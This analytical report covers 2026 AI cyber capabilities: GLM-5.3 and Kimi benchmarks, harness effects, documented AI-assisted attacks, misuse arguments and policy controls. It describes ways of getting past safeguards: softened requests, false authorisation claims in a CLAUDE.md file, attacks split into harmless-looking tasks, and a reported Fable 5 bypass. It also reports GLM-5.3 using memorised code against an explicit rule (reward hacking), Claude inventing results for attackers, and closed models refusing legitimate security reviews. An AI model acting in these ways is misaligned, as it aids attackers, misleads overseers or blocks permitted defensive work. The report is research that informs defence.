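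Kimi K3's weak exploit score is surprising for a model that nearly matched Claude at programming. The Decoder suggests that the cause may be distillation. A US official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would include plenty of programming but very little exploit writing. This explanation is speculative and rests on an allegation. A simpler one is that Moonshot may not have trained the model much on security work. The next open-weight model showed that such training can help a lot.

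### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it perform security tasks in controlled environments.

The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own comparison with Claude Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations:

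| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploit tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Exploit tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far worse at exploiting them. It completed 58% as many tasks as Mythos 5 when given two hours and 53% as many when given six, which is consistent with AISI's finding that the gap is larger on longer tasks.

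The developer reported these figures, but outside tests support the main points. On September 17, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done in April. In *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi (2026) describes the two models' results as close. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is also more than double the score the UK and US institutes measured for GLM-5.2.

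Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to such models. Their comparison with Mythos Preview is still plausible. CAISI had measured a score of 57.2% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai measured for GLM-5.3, although the two testers may have used different set-ups.

This partly answers the question AISI left open in July. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability when it appeared, but an open-weight model came near its level in less than five months.

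GLM-5.3's refusals offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that required it to build an exploit as an agent.

### The lag on Epoch AI's cyber index

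Epoch AI combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a cyber version of its general index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave these scores on October 23:

| Model | Month of release (2026) | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April | 165 |
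| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | – | 171 |

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months because GLM-5.3 falls between closed models from March and April. This seems to conflict with the narrowing gap that AISI found because AISI compares release dates, while Epoch AI counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. By release date, GLM-5.3's lag on the index is about four to five months, similar to GLM-5.2's on AISI's short tasks. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

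Other estimates of the lag are similar. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, but put it six months behind in overall ability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which rates models by how long their tasks would take a human expert, puts the earlier GLM-5 at 5.7 months behind. That is longer than the average lag of four months on Epoch AI's general index in early 2026, whereas CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber ability than overall, so it isn't clear whether open-weight models are weaker or stronger at hacking than at other work.

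The October estimate may also be out of date. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which early benchmark results suggested might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

### Memorised code and broken instructions

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each had several dependent stages, and the agent had to choose a route and recover when one failed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The "at least once" measure is also generous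 because it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

In a separate test, Irregular looked at how the model found vulnerabilities that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one and see what has changed. The remembered code sometimes gave the first clue and sometimes only supported what the model had already found.

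That test had no rule against using memory. In another, Irregular prohibited the model from writing out memorised code, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to get the right answer. A grader who checked only the answers would have missed the violation. Irregular regards this behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting the result that a test rewards while evading the point of the test.

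These findings weaken some of the evidence for GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws. CyberGym uses known vulnerabilities, so the model could have seen the programs, and perhaps the flaws, in training. Blocking internet access doesn't prevent a model from using memorised code, because the code is stored in its weights. Irregular has also seen closed models give answers that draw on memorised code, so the problem affects comparisons between models less than it affects the scores themselves.

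An agent that ignores the limits in its instructions is a risk to anyone who uses it, including a defender who tells it to stay within one system. An attacker may care less, although such an agent is also less dependable.

### Turning Firefox fixes into attacks

One experiment tested agents on new vulnerabilities, so memory of old ones can't explain the results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for security fixes before most users receive them in an update. The time in between is called the patch gap, and anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack users who don't have the fix yet.

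*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits from the fixes in six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. For each version, the agent had up to 48 hours and only the information available on the day of release. It succeeded in all six cases, each time producing a web page that could read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the computing cost was about $1,000 per version.

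The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and trials to build a realistic offline environment. The six successful attacks account for about $6,000 of this. The experiment therefore shows that an additional attack is cheap for someone with a working set-up, but not that a beginner with $1,000 could have done the same.

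The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second vulnerability that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. With that flaw fixed, the next attack would probably be harder and might cost more. But an agent that uses an unpublished flaw is doing more than reading fixes.

Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failures do show that the Firefox result doesn't automatically extend to other well-protected software.

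Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports a similar test of a closed model, Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. This result is not directly comparable to GLM-5.3's 6 out of 6, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, many of which may be of little use to an attacker, while Epoch AI counted browser versions, each of which may contain several fixes to choose from. Anthropic also points out that an exploit is only one part of a real attack. An attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

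Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through Z.ai and other companies, and none of them blocked the work. Defenders can respond by shortening the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

### How much the harness contributes

Most of these tests compare models and provide little evidence about harnesses. The clearest evidence that the model matters comes from exploit building. CAISI runs agents in a simple loop that it doesn't tune for each model. In this setup, the leading US models achieved full code execution on about half of the ExploitBench vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Z.ai's figures suggest that further training more than doubled GLM's score within two months. A harness that improved every model a little would leave most of these differences in place.

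Finding bugs seems to differ from exploiting them. In a 2026 comparison, Iozzo found that a good harness closed most of the gap in finding bugs. This is plausible because a search for bugs divides easily into separate tasks, and software can often confirm whether a reported bug is real. A weaker model can therefore make up for a low success rate by searching more. Extra searching helps less with building an exploit, which is usually one long task in which each stage depends on the last. Z.ai's results show the same division, since GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Z.ai's training for vulnerability finding could also explain that difference.

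One harness setting has a surprisingly large effect, namely the number of tokens an agent may use before the harness stops it. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, that length rose to 10.5 hours. Since 2024 the length has doubled every 5.7 months, so a rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours is equivalent to:

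5.7 × log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 10 months of progress

Part of that gain comes from retrying tasks the model had failed, which can raise the score even if the limit stays the same. Still, a test with a tight limit can seriously understate what an agent would do for someone willing to pay for a higher one.

A higher token limit doesn't necessarily shorten the lag between open-weight and closed models, because it seems to help both about equally. When AISI raised its limit on the short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

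People can also improve an open-weight agent after its release. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton-led study, found that a small computing budget was enough to substantially improve such an agent's results on hacking exercises. The exercises were fairly easy and the model is now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to GLM-5.3 or to a real network. The study is still a good reason to treat a score from release day as a minimum, since users can keep working on the model.

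Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) goes further, arguing that testing a model without its harness and tools "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber defence to the US government, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The token results support its claim that such tests understate the risk, but they don't support treating the harness as more important than the model, at least for building exploits.

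To measure properly how much the harness contributes, someone would have to run an open-weight model and a closed model in both a simple harness and a specialised one, on the same simulated network and with the same token limit. If GLM-5.2 got past step 11 in the specialised harness, that would suggest it had stalled there because of poor planning and persistence, which other people could fix with code. If it still stopped there, they would have to wait for a better model.

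## Whether shared harnesses and open weights make misuse easier

An agent that can attack a test network only adds to real harm if someone with bad intentions gets it, uses it and achieves more than they would have without it. The argument that shared harnesses and open weights make misuse easier therefore needs four premises:

1. Capable agents are available without supervision.
2. People with harmful aims adopt them.
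3. The agents supply something those people lacked.
4. Defenders don't gain as much from the same tools.

Unsupervised agents exist, and attackers have adopted agents. But in most documented cases they used closed models, and what they gained varied by attacker. Whether attackers gain more than defenders is the least certain part of the argument.

### How much supervision open weights remove

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that once a model's weights are public, nobody can monitor or ban all of its users. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but CAISI notes that people who host it themselves can get around its safeguards. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, users of Russian-language hacking forums were soon discussing how easy doing so was with GLM-5.2. Some of them only had to say that they wanted to protect their own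 company.

Harnesses for attacks are public too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that programs such as PentAGI, which anyone can download, reproduce much of the harness design that a state-sponsored group used in 2025.

One objection is that running a strong model privately is still difficult. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* suggests eight NVIDIA H200 data-centre cards for GLM-5.2. An attacker without such hardware has to use a smaller model or rent a large one from a host that may keep records. However, none of the hosts Epoch AI used blocked its work on Firefox exploits.

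A stronger objection is that closed models are less well supervised than the argument assumes. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in more than 1,000 sessions. GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus flagged nine. Each time, the hacker softened the request, said he had permission to test the system, and got the help he wanted. Switching to an open-weight model would therefore have removed few obstacles for him.

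Attackers also steal API keys, the codes that identify a provider's paying customers. The attackers' requests then appear to come from the key's owner, who gets the bill. But a provider that discovers the theft can cut off the attacker and warn the victims, as Anthropic did in several cases. No provider can do this when the model is privately hosted. This difference may be growing, since Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards.

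### Documented attacks

The cases below come mainly from companies that investigated the attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the lone criminal, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the state-sponsored group. Anthropic's 2026 report describes the hacktivist, a hacker with political aims. OALABS, a security research group, obtained the working files of the man in Addis Ababa. The Israeli company Dream uncovered the attack on Taiwan, and Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports the damage.

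| Date | Attacker | Harness and model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | One criminal | Claude Code, closed model | At least 17 organisations potentially affected, with ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 |
| September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Own harness built on Claude Code, closed model | About 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions |
| Spring 2026 | French-speaking hacktivist | Own harness, closed Claude models | At least four websites taken over and about 140,000 records copied from a political campaign platform |
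| Reported June 2026 | Young man in Addis Ababa | Claude and Codex, closed models | At least 14 companies breached |
| July 2026 | Unidentified group | Hermes and OpenClaw, both open source, model unclear | At least 85 Taiwanese government accounts compromised and over 2,500 personnel records taken |

The criminal in the 2025 case used ordinary features of Claude Code. They put standing instructions in a `CLAUDE.md` file, including a false claim to be an authorised security tester. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses and later analysed stolen financial data to decide how much ransom to demand.

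The state-sponsored group built more of its own software. It connected Claude Code to open-source security tools through MCP and divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the riskier steps. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check them.

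In Taiwan, the attackers' software ran up to eight sub-agents at once, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Calling the attack "fully autonomous" goes too far, because Taiwan's digital ministry said the attackers combined manual work with agents, as Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. They also quote Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, who said that a "capable operator" must have chosen the targets and set the goals. Dream declined to share its data with Blanchard and Satter.

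The Taiwan attack is good evidence that people with harmful aims adopt published harnesses, but it isn't evidence that they have adopted open-weight models. Hermes and OpenClaw are open-source harnesses, but users can connect them to closed models, and neither Focus Taiwan nor Blanchard and Satter name the model used in the attack.

The lack of clear open-weight cases doesn't show that such attacks are rare. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which can only see the use of Claude, and an attacker with a private model leaves no records with a provider. Still, OALABS and Dream worked from files the attackers had left behind, and investigators could find attacks with open-weight models the same way.

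*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Eighty percent had used Claude Code, but Anthropic scored these accounts as no riskier than those that had used only the chat app or direct access to the model. Having a good general-purpose harness therefore didn't distinguish the most dangerous attackers.

Guru and colleagues nevertheless expect attackers' custom harnesses to become the main sign of danger. Their chief example is the state-sponsored group, which received the maximum risk score although it used about the same number of attack techniques as many medium-risk accounts. This is only one case, and the score also depends on who the attacker is and how much damage they do, so a state group that broke into government systems would have scored highly with almost any harness.

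### What the attackers had been missing

Lack of skill seems to have been the main limit on the man in Addis Ababa. He gave vague instructions, and Claude researched the targets, wrote the exploits and collected the data. But Claude didn't make him a competent criminal. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) says he asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name and education history, in the same sessions that investigators later read. The logs contain no evidence that he made money from the attacks.

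The state-sponsored group already had skilled people, so it gained labour rather than skill. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude works for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

Gaining access was the main problem for criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Most of their intrusions began with stolen passwords or keys. One of the criminals downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for keys that programmers had left in the code. Criminals used these methods before AI, but agents help them exploit what they find much faster. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

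Infrastructure and motive are harder for an agent to supply. An attacker still needs machines to work from and a way to turn stolen data into money. If a crime attracts few people, making it easier will add few criminals. Lack of motive does little to limit extortion, which pays well, but it may do more to limit attacks that bring no profit.

Some doubt that most criminals can use agents well. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that criminals' skill at using AI hadn't caught up with their desire to use it, and that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs in real use weren't very good. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks software flaws, also found that much of the public AI-written exploit code for flaws from 2025 didn't work or was fake. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, says VulnCheck most often rejects published exploits because they contain no exploit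 code.

People can publish fake exploits for attention, while a criminal has good reason to keep a working one private. A harness can also filter out code that doesn't work. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose agents studied the software of network devices, wrote exploits, tested them on copies in a lab and revised them until they worked. They found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. Two members of the group were undergraduates, though one had interned at a security company.

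### The biology trial

The best controlled test of whether AI gives people skills they lack is in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters turned off.

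Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Much of the work depended on practical technique, which is hard to convey in writing.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI gives useful help. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

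The trial also did not test newer models, experienced users or agents in harnesses. Its results can't be applied directly to hacking, where an agent can do much of the work itself instead of explaining it to a beginner.

### Saxe's case that GLM-5.2 mattered more than Mythos

Saxe, a security researcher, thinks fear of exposure held attackers back. Providers of closed models keep records, which may reveal an attacker's methods and targets if the attacker is later discovered. GLM-5.2 removed this risk in June 2026 because attackers could run it privately. Claude Mythos was more capable, but it ran on Anthropic's servers, where staff watched for misuse. Saxe therefore called GLM-5.2 the real emergency and predicted a black market in harnesses and privately hosted models.

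Saxe probably overstated GLM-5.2's ability. The essay cites reports that it matched or nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI found its cyber skills similar to those of the older Opus 4.6. This doesn't refute the argument, because the man in Addis Ababa breached 14 companies with the even older Opus 4.5. Uren says the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine, but cites no test of this. Uren also thought in June that open-weight models speed up experts' work but can't run whole campaigns by themselves. Kimi K3 has since completed one simulated attack in ten attempts.

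The claim about deterrence is weaker. Monitoring didn't deter the man in Addis Ababa. Anthropic's 2026 report also describes attackers using Claude up to August, two months after GLM-5.2's release. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. These attackers evidently valued a better model more than privacy, or thought stolen keys would hide them well enough. But anyone who switched to GLM-5.2 would have disappeared from Anthropic's records, so we can't tell how many did.

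A reader who commented on Saxe's essay was surprised that criminals hadn't already adopted DeepSeek V4 on a large scale, and suggested that this was because large models are hard to run and renting them risks exposing criminals to monitoring. If that is right, the black market Saxe predicted would matter a great deal, because criminals could use it to rent a model without having to run it themselves or risk being monitored.

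### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders use the same open models and harnesses, sometimes because closed models won't help them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after leading American models declined, according to Axios. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex both refused to finish a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent that Ng's team had written. The team completed the review by running Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in OpenWorker itself. Ng campaigns for open models, but the example shows that strict safeguards can block legitimate security work. People can also get around safeguards by lying, as the man in Addis Ababa did with older models.

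Agents are also finding many flaws that defenders can then fix. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws from all sources in 2026 by November 13. CVE.ICU, which keeps a separate count, recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI.

VulnCheck says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws would still rise on these figures, from about 670 in 2025 to 1,400 in 2026.

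Other counts suggest a smaller rise:

- Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
- Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. That is about two-thirds more per month.
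- About 200 flaws were under attack within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025, according to The Next Web.

Most of these counts point to more exploitation, but the increase is much smaller than the increase in the number of flaws found. The counts use different definitions, though, and attackers may yet exploit flaws published late in 2026. AI-found flaws don't seem unusually dangerous either. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%.

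None of these figures measures AI misuse directly. They leave out attacks that begin with a stolen password, as most of the ShinyHunters intrusions did. They also don't show whether an attacker used an agent.

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Microsoft's monthly updates covered about 100 flaws on average before June 2026 and 1,415 in October. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into exploits, as Epoch AI did with Firefox. More fixes therefore help organisations that install them quickly but can expose those that don't.

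Agents may also help attackers avoid detection. A Russian-linked espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing ways to recognise their tools, but this works less well if an agent can replace the tools automatically.

Defenders' position could improve over time. Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security unit, expect the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has searched through old code. Until then, a large software company can have agents search its code and send out fixes every week, but a small organisation that relies on old software may have no staff to install them.

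## What developers and governments can still restrict

Many organisations repair their software slowly, so some people want to keep the most capable agents away from attackers for as long as possible. Developers and governments can try to do this at six points:

| Point of control | Who can act | Reversible? | What a low-resource actor could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Its developer | Withholding new versions is, publishing code isn't | Another open harness |
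| Access to a closed model | Its developer and the developer's government | Yes | A rival closed model or an open-weight one |
| Training on a closed model's outputs | The closed model's developer | Closing an account is, but outputs already collected remain | A model that someone else has trained |
| Release of weights | The model's developer and its government | A delay is, a release isn't | Older weights |
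| Hosting | Hosting companies and governments | Yes | A host abroad or a smaller model at home |
| Chips | Chip makers and governments | A sales ban is, but delivered chips remain | A gaming card or rented time |

### Limits on harnesses

Anthropic can still decide which harnesses may use its models, even though copyright takedowns didn't remove every copy of Claude Code's leaked source. In January 2026 it stopped OpenCode and similar harnesses from using Claude through customers' flat-price subscriptions. These harnesses had been disguising their requests as Claude Code's, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic blamed them for faults it couldn't diagnose, while many developers suspected that the real reason was cost. The top subscription cost $200 a month, and one developer estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use over $1,000 worth of tokens at metered prices.

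Anthropic then banned outside agents from its subscriptions more broadly on April 4, when an estimated 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). In May it promised to allow them again with a separate monthly credit, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported, but it dropped that plan in June. Max subscribers now get $100 or $200 a month to spend on their own apps and agents, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. Anthropic still forbids other developers from routing requests through their users' subscriptions.

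These limits make outside harnesses more expensive to use with Claude, but anyone with an API key can still pay by the token and use Claude in any harness. OpenCode's developers also responded to the January block by announcing that they would work with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode.

### Vetting the users of closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI offer their most cyber-capable models only to approved users. Security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the current version of Anthropic's restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse.

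OpenAI offers vetted cyber defenders two levels of access, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red provides a special version, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests on advanced security requests, the public version of Sol responded to 1.5%, the Blue version to 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%. Removing the system-level safeguards therefore barely changed Sol's response rate, probably because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse such requests.

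A developer can withdraw an approved user's access at any time. It can also give people the results of a model's work without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a list of flaws or suggested fixes. Users of these products can't ask the model to write an exploit. Legitimate researchers and attackers who fail the vetting can still turn to an open-weight model.

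### The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can restrict closed models too. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

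The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the bypass was minor. But if its account is right, the order kept foreign users from getting help they could have got from a model on their own servers.

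The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26 and lifted the whole order on June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

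Lifting the order didn't settle whether it had been lawful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to treat remote access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers think it doesn't have that power yet. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

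### Training on a closed model's outputs

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to train competing models. Anthropic can enforce the terms by closing accounts. It cut off OpenAI in August 2025 and xAI in January 2026, although the reports concern competitive use of Claude more broadly than model training. xAI's staff had been using Claude through Cursor, a code editor, according to VentureBeat. Enforcement is harder when requests come through another company's product, because the provider may not know who is sending them.

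Small groups seldom need to train on Claude's outputs themselves, because they can download a model from a larger developer. Stricter enforcement would affect them mainly by slowing that developer's next release, and they would keep any model they already have.

### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, 2026, after two weeks of extra safety evaluation (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). In its description of the model, the company wrote that the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

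During those two weeks, people could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service, and vetted security partners helped evaluate it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, screened risky requests, and monitored the model's work. Only the refusals are part of the weights, and Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques often get past them.

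The GLM-5.3 licence adds little protection against criminals. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies but not small hosts, and an attacker can ignore the licence.

### Hosting and chips

Hosting is a more useful point of control for the largest models, because most small groups have to rent them. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB. That is only about 2.3 bits for each of its 753 billion parameters, probably too few for reliable agent work. But hosts don't always block misuse, as Epoch AI's work on Firefox exploits showed.

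*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that the government ban models that fail a safety review, and enforce the ban through download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is imperfect because files cost almost nothing to copy and people can share them without large platforms, as they did with Claude Code's source. A ban could still deter businesses and casual users and make the largest models harder to rent, but it would do little to stop people from using a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a gaming card. MacCarthy recognises that US law cannot reach offshore hosts and recommends cooperation with China.

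Chip controls act more slowly. They can make it harder to train the next model or host it, but they don't affect weights people have already downloaded. A chip shortage hasn't kept Chinese developers far behind the closed frontier, though they might have been closer with more chips. In June 2026, one company founder told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and data needed for a competitive frontier model (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has since come within about three months of the closed frontier on one index.

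### The defenders' head start

Even a temporary restriction can be useful if defenders repair software in the meantime. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

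The value of the head start depends on the lag and on the speed of repair. Suppose that defenders have found a flaw and fix a share *r* of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. When an open-weight model catches up after *L* months, the share still exposed is:

(1 − *r*)ᴸ

If defenders fix 30% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 24% are still exposed after four months and 8% after seven. If they fix only 10% a month, 66% are still exposed after four months and 48% after seven. A longer lag therefore helps most when defenders use the time to fix systems, and restrictions do little for organisations that rarely update their software. In practice, repair is less regular than this because some systems never get an update.

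Publishing a fix can shorten the head start, because an agent may turn the fix into an attack, as GLM-5.3 did with a Firefox fix. Users may then have only days to install the fix, no matter how long the lag between models is.

Restrictions can also reduce the time defenders have. The June order kept Mythos 5 from US organisations for two weeks, or about 7% to 12% of a lag of four to seven months. The loss was probably smaller because the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models. One security researcher told Axios that restricting leading US models could leave defenders less able to anticipate what Chinese models will do next.

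### The 2026 debate over open weights

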